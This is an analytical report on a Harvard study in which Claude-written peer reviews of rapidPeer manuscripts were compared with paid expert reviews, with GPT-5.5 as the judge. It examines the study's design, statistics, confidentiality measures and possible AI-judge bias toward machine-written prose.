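# The Harvard rapidPeer study: AI peer reviews compared with expert human reviews

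## Peer review, the rapidPeer service and the Harvard claim

In peer review, researchers assess another researcher's paper to help the author improve it and to help an editor decide whether to publish it. In October 2026 Gary King, director of Harvard University's Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS), and Steven Worthington, its director of data science, reported that an AI system now writes better reviews than well-paid human experts. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), they compared 134 pairs of reviews, each with one human and one AI review of the same manuscript. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct, and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

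The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, an IQSS service that pays outside experts to review drafts before they go to a journal. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 did most of the judging, and three former journal editors judged a small sample.

The paper has two versions, dated 22 and 28 October 2026, with identical abstracts and the same basic counts (124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews). In the revision, King and Worthington gave their robustness checks a separate section, added a discussion of possible threats to the inferences, and moved the table of author ratings from the appendix to the main text. Turner (2026) responded in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* on 24 October and can only have seen the first version, while EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) covers the revision.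 Both articles report that editors picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

Wider press coverage followed in November. King told Jones (2026), in *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"*, that the pair had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and so for their own service. The expectation stated in the paper is slightly less favourable to human reviewers, namely that AI would sometimes outperform them in some areas.

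### The two jobs of peer review

*Harvard Theological Review* handles submissions in a fairly ordinary way. Its editors may reject an obviously unsuitable paper at once. Otherwise the paper goes to double-blind review, in which neither author nor reviewer learns who the other is. According to the journal's *Review process*, the journal can reject the paper or ask for changes after either of two stages, passes the reviewers' comments to the author whatever the outcome, and hopes to reach a decision within three months.

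Editors use a peer review report to decide whether to publish a paper, and authors use it to improve the paper. A report can easily be useful for one purpose and not the other. A reviewer who writes "sound, but too minor for this journal" helps the editor but gives the author almost nothing to fix. If the reviewer instead carefully lists twenty fixable problems, the author benefits greatly, but the editor may still not know whether the paper deserves the space.

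Reviewers also write differently when more is at stake. Stephen Chaudoin, a Harvard political scientist who has used the IQSS service repeatedly, told Gottesman and Bernhardt in *Streamlining the Publication Process with the Magaro Peer Pre-Review Program* that because journal reviewers have a decision to make, they are more critical and concentrate on whatever stands in the way of publishing now. He suspected that the same person would write a different report on the same paper if reviewing it for a top journal.

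King and Worthington's result concerns the help given to authors. The rapidPeer instructions steer reviewers away from asking whether a paper suits a particular journal, so the human reports in the study were not meant to decide publication. Turner, who is generally favourable, emphasises this point and reads the study as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers. Turner argues that deciding what a field should read still needs a person who is accountable for the decision. King and Worthington measured the AI's advice but did not test whether authors who followed it ended up with better papers.

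Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, point out that researchers have no common definition of review quality across disciplines and no standard to measure it against. "Better" in the Harvard study therefore has to be defined by which review the judges ranked or scored higher, and how many of its statements held up when checked against the manuscript.

People want AI to review papers because ordinary peer review has faults. Authors complain most about delay. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a typical evaluation takes several months and that the whole cycle of rejection and revision may take years. In March 2026, Turner and two co-authors posted a paper proposing AI as a partial remedy for overburdened peer review. Turner reports that by late October the paper had been in peer review for more than six months because at least one reviewer was unavailable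 or had stopped responding.

Reviewers also disagree with each other a great deal. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results) of 45 studies, in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation. An author's chances therefore depend heavily on who reviews the manuscript. This matters for the Harvard study too, because 114 of its 124 manuscripts had only one human review, and a second expert might have written something quite different.

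Peer review also misses errors. Aczel and colleagues note that researchers have found 18 percent of statistical results in peer-reviewed psychology journals to be incorrectly reported. Reviewers can also be biased. At one computing conference, reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely than those who could not to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities. Such bias is the main argument for double-blind review.

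Most of this work is unpaid, as Jones notes, and there is too much of it. In *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review*, the radiologist Bruno (2026) says the fundamental fault is that there are too few reviewers for the volume of manuscripts. Aczel and colleagues had already listed AI-assisted reviews as a possible remedy in January 2025. They said AI would provide a massive workforce, but that the quality of its reviews was questionable and humans would need to check them. If King and Worthington are right, questionable quality is no longer a drawback, at least for the kind of review they studied.

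### How rapidPeer works

rapidPeer offers the advice without the verdict. It is open to social scientists at three universities: Harvard, Washington University in St. Louis and Notre Dame. "Social scientist" covers a lot of ground here, including economists, historians, psychologists, lawyers and public health researchers. The limit, set out in rapidPeer's *Submissions*, is that the research must deal with human beings as whole organisms, so a study of one metabolic system is out. Faculty and postdoctoral researchers may submit. So may graduate students working on a job market paper (the paper with which a new PhD applies for academic posts), and recent graduates for up to two years if the paper comes from their dissertation.

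The rapidPeer service accepts polished papers, rough drafts, single sections, grant proposals, book proposals and pre-registration plans, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The Harvard study used only scholarly papers.

The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The researcher requests an account through a form, and an administrator sets it up.
2. The researcher uploads a PDF without author names, and gives the names and institutions of all the authors separately.
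3. The researcher names eight to ten potential reviewers from other institutions. It is also possible to name people who should not see the paper, and to say what type of journal it is aimed at and which sections need the most attention.
4. The service finds a reviewer with the right expertise, who reads the anonymized document and writes a report.
5. The report goes back to the researcher, who revises the paper and submits it to a journal in the usual way.

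King and Worthington write that experts in the field select the reviewers, but in the third step the author suggests names. When Washington University joined in 2023, it described these suggestions as optional, with the programme's associate editors choosing reviewers if the author made none. The current checklist requires eight to ten names. This is consistent with King and Worthington's account, since an expert can choose from the author's list. But a reviewer may well be somebody the author hoped for, which could make the report better informed or gentler.

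The service aims to complete the whole process in 30 days, according to its main page, IQSS's *rapidPeer*. The actual pace seems close to that. WashU gave an average of just under four weeks in 2023, and IQSS's *Research Services*, a dashboard for the 2024 fiscal year, also gives four weeks. By comparison, Worthington, speaking to Gottesman and Bernhardt, estimated that journals take two months to a year to return the first set of reviews and six months to three years to complete the whole process.

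IQSS describes the service as free, which is true for authors, but someone has to pay the reviewers. In 2023 Washington University offered reviews to its faculty at cost, typically $500 per submission, and its Weidenbaum Center subsidised those in economics, sociology and political science. That price gives a rough idea of what a careful human review costs when reviewers are paid.

### From the Peer Pre-Review Program to rapidPeer

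IQSS launched the service in early 2019 as the Peer Pre-Review Program, with a gift from Alexander and Diviya Magaro, whose name it carried for some years. Well-connected academics already send drafts to friends before submitting them to journals, and the programme was meant to turn that practice into a regular service. Worthington told Gottesman and Bernhardt that early-career researchers often lack such a network and that the programme could fill the gap. Kosuke Imai, a professor of government and statistics who had come to Harvard in 2018, was among the first to use it, for a paper on a subject fairly new to him. He went on to use it five or six times, sometimes sending a second draft back to the same reviewer.

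Washington University's Weidenbaum Center became the first outside partner in April 2023. Salazar (2023) reported in *IQSS Welcomes WashU into Magaro Peer Pre-Review Consortium* that the Center brought its own associate editors and reviewers. IQSS still used the old name in its figures for fiscal 2024. The programme was called rapidPeer by 17 March 2025, when the Rooney Center (2025) announced that Notre Dame was taking part.

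It has stayed small. King and Worthington say that they used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which came to 124 papers, or fewer than twenty a year. A busy journal might receive that many in a few days. This small scale helps to explain both the quality of the human reviews and the modest size of the sample.

### Why these reviews make a harder test

King and Worthington took their human reviews from rapidPeer, whose reviewers were paid, were told to read the entire paper and be constructive, and pleased most of the authors they wrote for. If the reviews had come from an ordinary journal, a sceptic could have attributed the AI's win to tired, unpaid and late reviewers. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, has argued that the tired reviewer is the right comparison, because that is who would otherwise do the job. Turner, who relays the argument,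 notes that the Harvard design was in a way more favourable to the humans than it needed to be.

If AI reviews beat rapidPeer reports, they should beat the average journal report by more. That inference seems reasonable for advice to authors, but it does not extend to publication decisions. A rapidPeer reviewer has no reason to spend effort judging whether a paper is important enough for a leading journal, so a comparison with rapidPeer reports cannot show how well experts judge this or whether an AI does it better.

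King and Worthington write that they know of no collection of human reviews produced under better conditions. They base this partly on a survey in which 88 percent of the 74 authors who answered rated their review as high or very high in quality, and partly on conversations with former editors, who called the reports among the best they had seen. Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they sound. The survey did not ask the same authors to rate their journal reports, and people may be generous towards a free review that cannot get their paper rejected. King and Worthington themselves describe the conversations with editors as informal. Still, even if these are not literally human reviews "at their best", a paid expert with a month and a clear brief is a stronger comparison for AI than the usual volunteer.

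There is also the matter of who ran the contest. King and Worthington helped to create and operate rapidPeer, and EconoTimes notes that they disclose this as a conflict of interest. Worthington had earlier called pre-review "the ideal journal model from a researcher perspective". Their institutional interest lay in a human win, and King now says that the organisation will have to change what it does. That makes it hard to suspect them of choosing weak human reviews on purpose. (A startling result has its own attractions for any researcher, of course.)

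### A language model as reviewer and as judge

A language model is a computer program trained on a large collection of text. During training, it repeatedly predicts how a passage continues, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Further training makes it follow instructions. The user supplies a prompt, such as a question or a long document with directions, and the model generates an answer piece by piece. King and Worthington gave Claude Opus 4.8 a manuscript and instructions for reviewing it, and the model generated the report. Anthropic already had a newer model, Opus 5.5, which Turner used to review the Harvard paper itself two days after the date of the paper's first version.

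Such programs can produce false statements in a confident tone, including references to articles that do not exist. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, lists invented citations and excessive leniency among the standard worries about using them on scientific work. King and Worthington report finding no fabricated sources in the AI reviews.

An AI judge generates text in the same way as an AI reviewer, but with a different prompt. GPT-5.5 received two reviews of one manuscript, without being told which was human, and had to generate a ranking. In other comparisons it had to generate scores from 0 to 10. It had no separate instrument for measuring quality. Saying that an AI judge "prefers" a review means that the text it generated named that review as the better one.

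When a model compares two reviews, its choice can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which review it reads first. King and Worthington therefore ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a pair as decided only if the same review won both times. According to EconoTimes' account of the revised paper, the AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and the other two were undecided because the verdict changed with the order.

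Reversing the order of the reviews removes only the bias caused by their order. If GPT-5.5 systematically favors longer reviews, or prose that resembles its own, it will favor them in both orders and its verdict will look stable. A unanimous score from an AI judge could therefore reflect much better reviews or a consistent bias, and telling these apart requires other evidence.

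## How the human and AI reviews were produced

The Harvard comparison could be misleading if the judge was biased or if the AI and human reviewers worked under unequal conditions. If the AI had better instructions than the human reviewers, or information they could not have had, even a perfect judge's assessments would reflect those advantages as much as the reviewers' abilities.

### The manuscripts

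King and Worthington used every eligible paper that researchers sent to rapidPeer between 2019 and 2026, so they had little room to pick papers that suited an AI reviewer. Ten of the 124 papers had two independent human reviews, so there are 134 pairs.

The AI wrote one review per paper in each condition. Ten papers had two human reviews, and for these the study compared the same AI review with both. The 134 pairs therefore contain 124 different AI reviews, and a very good one could win twice. With so few repeats, this can't have changed the result much.

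The papers are not a random sample of social science. Their authors work at three universities, and most are presumably at Harvard, since the other two joined years later. Some had to take part, because Harvard faculty who win IQSS awards must use rapidPeer, according to the institute's *Eligibility*.

A more serious complaint is that the papers were almost all quantitative or empirical, with little qualitative work among them. A reader of the study's appendix made this point on Bluesky, and the computational social scientist Erz (2026) passed it on in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. King and Worthington, however, describe the papers as coming from a wide range of research, including statistical analyses, formal mathematical models and purely qualitative studies.

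Both descriptions can be true of the same collection, for example one with 118 statistical papers, three mathematical ones and three qualitative ones. King and Worthington's sentence gives the range of the papers, so it doesn't address the complaint, which is about the proportions.

What IQSS has written about the service suggests that the complaint is probably right. rapidPeer's *About the Journal* does invite research "with either a quantitative or qualitative focus". But IQSS's *Roadmap* aims the service at disciplines that focus on empirical research, and the host is, after all, an institute for quantitative social science. The published papers that IQSS displays as successes include a labour economics study of anti-Black media content in the 1890s and a psychology paper on the brain's visual cortex. (Empirical and quantitative are different things, of course. A study based on fifty interviews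 is empirical too.)

If so, the AI reviews still won, but the result applies to a narrower range of papers. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews so consistently that they must have won nearly all of the pairs with qualitative papers too. But a handful of wins is weak evidence. If there were five such papers, a reviewer with a 55 percent chance of winning each comparison would win all five about one time in twenty. The study has plenty of statistical papers, but for the editor of an ethnography journal, its result is only a hint. Erz does not doubt that language models review papers well, and has used them on drafts for a few years.

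### The human reviewers and their instructions

The programme vets its reviewers and matches them to drafts by expertise, according to Salazar. Reviewers must come from institutions other than the authors' own. IQSS's partner at Notre Dame says they come from more than 60 institutions worldwide.

King and Worthington say that rapidPeer pays reviewers well, but they don't give a sum. Washington University's price of about $500 per submission covered the whole service, so the reviewer's fee there was probably no higher. rapidPeer also tells reviewers that if they do a good job, they will probably get another paid review or a chance to submit a paper of their own. The chance to submit could be worth more than the fee to a professor outside the three universities, who otherwise can't use the service. Even so, IQSS lists better reviewer incentives among its plans for the service.

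Reviewers are instructed to read the whole paper, be constructive, and write at least one and a half to two pages that will help the author revise. King and Worthington contrast these instructions with habits they have seen in journal reviewers, such as looking for a fatal flaw on page 3 so they can stop reading.

An undated, anonymous advertisement on the job site Freelancer appears to reproduce an older version of these instructions. It is a weak source, but one sentence matches the description of the service in IQSS's *Funding* word for word, so the text is probably genuine. It contains seven questions for the reviewer, which match the seven areas on which, according to Dolan, the study later compared the reviews: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. The question on weaknesses, for example, is whether the author has identified the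 paper's problems before a hostile reader can, and the one on framing is whether a different research question or pitch would reach a wider audience. Reviewers are also told not to ask for work that belongs in the next study.

If the advertisement is genuine, the human reviewers had guidance on roughly the same points that the judge would later consider, which is fair to them. But the advertisement gives 1 to 1.5 pages as the typical length, so some early reviewers may have been aiming for a shorter review than the AI was. That would be less fair, because a longer review has more room for useful suggestions.

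### How good the human reviews were, and whether people wrote them

rapidPeer surveys authors a week after they receive a review. The 88 percent of 74 respondents who rated their review high or very high in quality amounts to about 65 people. The median respondent's willingness to recommend the service was 10 out of 10.

The authors who did not respond could change this result considerably. If each of the 74 answers concerned a different paper in the study, 50 papers have no rating. The share of satisfied authors would fall to 52 percent if all 50 of those authors were dissatisfied, and rise to 93 percent if they were all satisfied. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, since people usually fail to respond for ordinary reasons such as a full inbox. But an author who received a poor review has less reason to fill in the service's form.

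Some customers used the service more than once. Kosuke Imai used it five or six times, so there may be far fewer than 124 separate authors, and the response rate may be higher than it looks. Repeat customers also liked the service the first time they used it.

A week is also too soon to know whether the advice worked, though some authors found out later. William Nomikos, a political scientist at Washington University, told WashU that a paper on violence against peacekeepers had received two extremely detailed reviews. After revisions, the journal *World Politics* invited Nomikos to revise and resubmit it, which is a good result at a leading journal. But universities don't publish bad experiences when they announce a partnership, so accounts like this show what a good rapidPeer review can do but are weak evidence about the typical one.

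King and Worthington give three reasons for thinking that none of the human reviews came from a chatbot. Many of the reviews predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The quality and style of the reviews did not change over time. And rapidPeer paid the reviewers and held them responsible for what they wrote.

The dates are by far the best of these arguments. Gottesman and Bernhardt counted more than 60 completed reviews in an article that was already online in April 2023, though their count may include reviews of grant proposals and other documents that the study left out. A steady style is decent supporting evidence, since heavy chatbot use in later years should have changed it somewhat. Payment seems a poor safeguard because it gives reviewers a reason to finish quickly as well as a reason to do well.

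Whether the human reviewers secretly used chatbots hardly affects the result. Turner reports that when GPT-5.5 ranked the pairs blind, no human review beat the AI review it was paired with, including those written before ChatGPT was released. Secret chatbot use cannot explain why those earlier reviews did so badly. It could still have narrowed the gap in later years if the chatbots helped, or widened it if they produced filler.

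### The two AI conditions

King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper once under each of two conditions, producing 248 reviews. They used the model's maximum reasoning setting, which lets it generate a long stretch of working text before its final answer. Each review came from an isolated call, so the model had no access to its other reviews.

The researchers generated only one AI review of a paper per condition. Picking the best of several would have made the AI look better than it is, but a single review doesn't show how much the model's advice on a paper would vary between runs.

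In the matched condition, the model received the anonymized manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it received the same manuscript with a prompt written for the task, and could search the web.

| | Human reviewer | AI, matched condition | AI, tuned condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | Anonymized | Anonymized, with figures and tables | Same as matched |
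| Instructions | rapidPeer guidelines | The same guidelines, word for word | Prompt written for the AI |
| Supplementary files | Available | Not supplied | Not supplied |
| Web search | Up to the reviewer | None | Used for every review, 12.4 searches on average |
| Work published after the draft | Not yet available | Possibly in the training data | Possibly in the training data or search results |

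The matched condition is the better test of reviewing ability, because the human reviewers and the AI got the same instructions. The tuned condition is closer to what an author or journal could get in practice, because someone who wanted a good AI review would not turn off web search or give the model a document written for professors.

King and Worthington say that they wrote the custom prompt before any judging took place, never adjusted it in response to the judges' scores, and kept the judging criteria out of it. These are the right precautions against tuning a prompt until it produces reviews that the judges like but that may not be better in any other way. However, the same two people designed both the prompt and the judging, so their idea of a good review may have shaped both. The matched condition largely avoids this problem because it uses the instructions that rapidPeer gives to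 human reviewers.

### Who had the advantage

King and Worthington name two differences that remained even in the matched condition. One is that only the human reviewers could consult supplementary files, such as an appendix with extra statistical tests. This favours the humans, because an AI reviewer might ask for a test that the author had already reported in the appendix, a mistake a human reviewer could avoid by opening the file.

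However, the advantage may be smaller than it sounds. GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone, so it couldn't tell whether a test requested by a reviewer was already in the paper's appendix.

The other difference favours the AI. Its training data may include work published after the author submitted the draft. For example, a model trained after 2022 could recommend a method from that year, which someone reviewing the paper in 2019 could not have known about. Some rapidPeer papers have since appeared in journals, so the training data might even contain the published version of the paper under review, with the improvements that earlier reviewers had asked for. King and Worthington tested whether such hindsight explained the AI's success, and a later section describes their test along with the other checks for bias.

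Web search makes hindsight easier in the tuned condition, because the model could find the later literature online. In the matched condition, the lack of search put the model at a disadvantage, since a professor can look up a half-remembered article or check whether somebody has already published the idea.

The human reviewers may also have received requests from authors that the AI did not, a difference King and Worthington do not list. rapidPeer lets authors ask for attention to particular sections, and WashU told its researchers that they could also send questions for the reviewer. King and Worthington describe the AI's input in the matched condition as the manuscript and the guidelines, and do not mention such requests. If a human reviewer spent half a page on something the author had asked about, a judge unaware of the request might think the review lopsided, even though the author would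 probably have been very pleased with it. This would favour the AI, but it is hard to guess how often it happened.

These differences don't all favor the same side, and none looks large enough to produce a near-total win on its own. Hindsight is the biggest concern because it could have helped with many of the older papers.

### Keeping unpublished drafts confidential

Authors sent these manuscripts to rapidPeer before publication, expecting one or two people to read them in confidence. To get an AI review, King and Worthington had to send each draft to a model running on a company's computers. The main fear is that the company might train later models on the text, which could then reproduce an author's unpublished ideas.

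Erz, who is critical on other points, credits King and Worthington with asking for a review by an institutional review board, the university committee that checks research for risks to the people involved, and with taking steps to keep the papers out of Anthropic's and OpenAI's training data. Turner notes that they disclosed using an enterprise account but didn't really explain how they used AI. Businesses and universities buy such accounts partly because the contracts normally bar the provider from training on customers' text. Removing authors' names from the papers also helps a little, although a specialist can often guess who wrote a paper from its topic and data.

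Web search adds a smaller risk, because a search for an unpublished idea can reveal part of it. The tuned condition averaged 12.4 searches per review, or about 1,500 in total. A promise not to train on the manuscript does not by itself restrict what a search provider does with the queries.

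## How an AI judge compared the reviews

King and Worthington needed to judge each of the 134 pairs of reviews, both overall and on particular aspects such as methods. They gave most of this work to GPT-5.5 because experts would have needed a great deal of time to do it all. GPT-5.5 was at least not judging reviews written by another model from the same company.

### The judging procedure

For each paper, GPT-5.5 went through four steps:

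1. From the manuscript alone, it listed which of seven review areas applied.
2. From the two reviews alone, it ranked one above the other overall.
3. It ranked the two reviews again within each area on the list.
4. It scored each review from 0 to 10.

The researchers first removed the formatting and any label of origin from both reviews, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a detailed account of the paper's first version by a Chinese AI news outlet. This helps hide which review came from a chatbot, because a chatbot's headings and bullet points are easy to recognise, but it doesn't change the wording, which is often recognisable too.

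King and Worthington included the first step so that the judge would not compare reviews on figures when a paper had none. They fixed the list once per paper, before the judge saw either review. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 could have dropped figures from the list when a human reviewer ignored them, or added topics because the AI review discussed them at length.

Because the list of areas is fixed, a human review that doesn't mention a paper's six charts will do badly on figures and tables, even if the charts were fine and the reviewer sensibly spent the space on a broken argument. The area results therefore measure coverage as well as quality. This is fair in one sense, since rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, but an author might prefer a review that covers three areas very well to one that covers all seven adequately.

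Another weakness is that the judge did not have the manuscript in the second step, so it would have had difficulty telling a confident but wrong objection from a correct one. King and Worthington later repeated the comparison and gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript. Dolan reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and never preferred the human review in both orders. So the missing manuscript does not explain the result, although GPT-5.5 still had to find any mistakes on its own. The claim audit is a better test of accuracy because it checked individual statements against the manuscript.

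### Where the seven areas came from

The seven areas are theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources (the earlier work that a paper cites or ought to cite). Erz relays a complaint from a reader of the appendix that a language model generated these categories and that nobody checked them against categories devised by people. The study therefore has no statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters choose the same category, after allowing for chance agreement.

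Dolan describes the seven categories as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas, and they match the seven questions in what appears to be an older version of the service's instructions. 新智元 counts 13 guidelines in the instructions that the AI received. A model may well have condensed those 13 into seven headings. If so, the complaint that a model wrote the list is accurate, but the topics still came from people. This matters because a model that invented the categories from nothing might have produced ones in which AI reviews do well.

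The objection is partly right. Without a check by people, it is hard to know whether researchers would draw the boundaries between areas in the same places. For example, a reviewer's comment that a study's control group differs from its treatment group in age could belong under methods or under weaknesses, and a judge might reasonably give credit for it under both. A reviewer who is good at finding flaws would then win two areas with one skill, so the seven wins are not independent of each other.

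The overall result depends much less on the categories, because GPT-5.5 ranked the reviews overall in a separate judgment rather than adding up the area wins.

### Why the judge read each pair twice

A review won a pair only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders.

A judge that always picks whichever review comes first would pick the human review in one order and the AI review in the other. Its two verdicts would conflict for every pair, so it would decide no pairs.

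A judge who flipped a coin each time would have a 25 percent chance (one half times one half) of picking the AI review twice, and the same chance of picking the human review twice. In the remaining 50 percent of pairs, the two flips would disagree and the pair would be undecided.

A third judge always picks the longer review. It picks the same review in either order, so every pair has a winner. If the AI review is longer in nine pairs out of ten, it wins 90 percent of the time, even if its advice is bad.

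| Judge | AI wins | Human wins | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first review | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer review, with the AI's longer in 90% of pairs | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, overall ranking | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.5's results look nothing like those of the first two judges. It was responding very consistently to something in the reviews themselves. But its results look rather like those of the third judge, whose consistent preference the rule can't detect.

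In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) repeats the criticism that AI models think alike, so one model's approval of another's review is weak evidence. King and Worthington ran separate checks for such a bias, including one in which an AI rewrote the human reviews in its own style.

The rule can also make a lead look bigger, because it leaves undecided pairs out of the count. If a judge picks the AI review 70 percent of the time, independently in each order, the AI wins 49 percent of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), the human reviewer wins 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), and 42 percent are undecided. The AI's win rate among decided pairs is then 49 out of 58, or 84 percent.

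This hardly matters for the overall ranking, because only two pairs were undecided. GPT-5.5 picked the AI review in 266 of 268 individual readings. It could matter more for the individual areas, for which 新智元 gives win percentages without the number of undecided pairs.

### What GPT-5.5 preferred

The AI reviewer won all 132 decided pairs in the tuned condition, where it had a custom prompt and web search. EconoTimes found a small inconsistency in the revised paper of 28 October. The text and results table give 132 wins, but the main chart appears to show 134 out of 134, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

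The most likely explanation is that somebody used the number of pairs compared as the number decided. According to the caption, which Turner reproduces from the first version, the chart summarises evaluations of 134 pairs. Confusing the two numbers would make very little difference, because the AI would still have won 98.5 percent even if both undecided pairs counted as losses.

The results by area come from 新智元's report on the first version. The AI won 100 percent of comparisons on weaknesses, methods and sources, and 99 percent on figures and tables. It won 92 percent each on theory and idea, framing, and communication.

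On their project page, King and Worthington give the range as 87 to 100 percent, overall and in every area. The 87 percent probably comes from the three former editors, whose verdicts appear in the same chart and who chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (87 percent). GPT-5.5's own range was therefore 92 to 100 percent.

The three lowest areas include the ones where one might expect an expert to have an edge, since it takes some feel for a field to decide whether an idea is new enough to matter or whether a different pitch would win more readers. The human reviewers did a little better there than on methods, but GPT-5.5 still judged their reviews better only about 8 percent of the time.

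The AI reviews scored 8.7 on average and the human reviews 6.0. The gaps were largest on sources, where the AI averaged 9.55 and the human reviewers 4.73, and on figures and tables, where the averages were 7.57 and 2.95. Much of the gap on figures and tables is presumably due to missing comments rather than bad advice, since 新智元 reports that quite a few human reviews didn't mention the figures at all.

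These two areas account for a good part of the AI's lead. As a rough guide, if the overall scores were plain averages of the seven area scores, the AI would lead by about 1.9 points on the other five, compared with 2.7 points overall. (They may not be plain averages, since some areas don't apply to some papers.)

### How much came from the prompt and the web search

In the matched condition, where the AI had no web search, it won 62 percent of comparisons on sources, a modest lead. If all 134 pairs counted, that would be 83 wins, with a margin of error from roughly 53 to 70 percent. Specialists with years of reading were apparently a fair match for a model that had to rely on its training, but they lost every comparison on sources when the model could search the web.

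This makes sense because finding relevant articles is largely a matter of searching patiently. The tuned prompt also included instructions for Claude to look for earlier work the author had missed and to cite only what it found. A human reviewer could have done the same searches, but a dozen searches for one review is a lot to ask of a busy professor, even a paid one.

The 100 percent figure for sources depends on web search, and anyone quoting it should say so. It describes what an AI reviewer with search can do, which most authors will care about, but it is poor evidence that the model knows the literature better than experts do.

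The custom prompt and web search affect the overall scores much less. As part of a test for hindsight, King and Worthington split the matched reviews by year of submission. 新智元 reports average scores of 8.2 for papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 for papers from 2025 and 2026. If papers from the years between scored similarly, the custom prompt and web search together added only about half a point. The AI was about two points ahead of the human reviewers when it had the same instructions and no tools, so roughly four-fifths of its lead remains in that fairer comparison.

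### What 132 wins in a row can show

King and Worthington reported their main results as plain percentages and averages. Readers can easily work out how much of the result could be luck.

Suppose the AI's true chance of winning a decided pair were 95 percent. The chance of 132 wins in a row would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 132 times, which is about 1 in 870. If its true chance were 99 percent, an unbroken run would be quite likely, at about 27 percent. The standard exact method for a 95 percent confidence interval looks for the win rate, *p*, at which an unbroken run would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

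*p*¹³² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.972

The lower bound is therefore about 97 percent, so the data are compatible with a human reviewer winning one decided pair in a hundred, or even one in forty, but hardly with one in ten.

This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they aren't fully independent. Ten of the AI reviews count twice, some authors submitted several papers, and some people probably wrote more than one of the human reviews.

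None of this changes the bound much. Using one pair per paper and leaving out both undecided pairs would give at least 122 wins in a row, and the bound would still be 97 percent. Even if the overlaps left the study with only as much information as 60 independent pairs, the bound would be 94 percent.

The verdicts also depend on each other in a more worrying way, because Claude wrote all the AI reviews and GPT-5.5 judged all the pairs. If GPT-5.5 favors something that Claude's reviews always contain, that bias affects every verdict, and 132 verdicts are hardly better evidence than 20. The 97 percent bound accounts for chance in which papers and reviewers were sampled, but not for a biased judge, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that bias.

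### How large the gap is

A win rate near 100 percent can reflect a small difference in quality, just as a sprinter can win every race by a hundredth of a second.

The AI's win rate depends on the average gap between the reviews relative to how much that gap varies from pair to pair, so a small gap and a large one can produce the same win rate. If AI reviews were on average only 0.2 points better on a ten-point scale, and the gaps followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.08, the AI would win 99.4 percent of the time. It would win just as often if the average gap were 2.7 points, more than thirteen times as large, with a standard deviation of 1.08.

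The scores are more useful here, and they suggest a large gap. King and Worthington also looked at the top 40 percent of human reviews by score, and then at the 28 pairs in which the human review came closest to the AI's. The gap was much smaller among these reviews, but according to 新智元, the human reviewers won none of these comparisons either, and the highest-scoring human review was still 0.7 points behind.

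GPT-5.5's scores are hard to interpret because no outside standard defines a 6 or a 9. The difference between them could be three important suggestions or just more thorough coverage of the paper. King and Worthington cite research showing that AI reviews that are fluent but generic can get inflated scores for overall quality. GPT-5.5 also produced the rankings, so any bias in the scores is likely to be in the rankings too.

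The ten papers with two human reviews could show how much GPT-5.5's scores typically differ between two experts who read the same manuscript. If they differ by two points or more, the AI's 2.7-point advantage over human reviewers is little more than the advantage of the better of two human reviewers over the other. If they differ by half a point, 2.7 is a very large gap. Ten papers would give only a rough estimate, but it would be easier to interpret than the raw scores.

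## Was the AI judge biased towards AI writing?

GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair it decided. Erz argues that results this one-sided are rare enough in research to raise suspicion. A huge difference in quality can produce them, as when a chess program plays a grandmaster, but so can a judge that favors a feature of AI reviews that doesn't help authors.

GPT-5.5 might favor the way AI models write. It might reward length, polish, or comments general enough to suit any paper. Or its criteria for what deserves comment might match Claude's, so it would miss whatever Claude left out. King and Worthington took the problem seriously, and the robustness section of their revised paper has at least eleven parts.

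### A taste for machine prose

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) adapted a design from research on job discrimination. Language models chose between two products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. They tended to pick the one described by a model.

As a precaution, King and Worthington had one company's model judge another's, and they write that their reviewer and judge "share no lineage". This prevents Claude from favouring its own writing, but it does little about a preference for AI writing in general, which may well be the bigger problem. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data from *AI-AI Bias*, comparing which model wrote each description with which model chose it. If models favoured their own prose, the preference should have been strongest when the same model was both writer and chooser.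 The paper found no detectable extra preference in those cases.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) shows that an AI judge can strongly prefer AI writing even when another company's model wrote it. Experts compared surveys of the scientific literature and ranked the human drafts first. The AI judge, Alibaba's Qwen, gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave those by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a rating of 2490. A 400-point Elo lead means an expected ten wins for every loss, so a gap of 2,180 points means that the human draft should win fewer than one comparison in 250,000.

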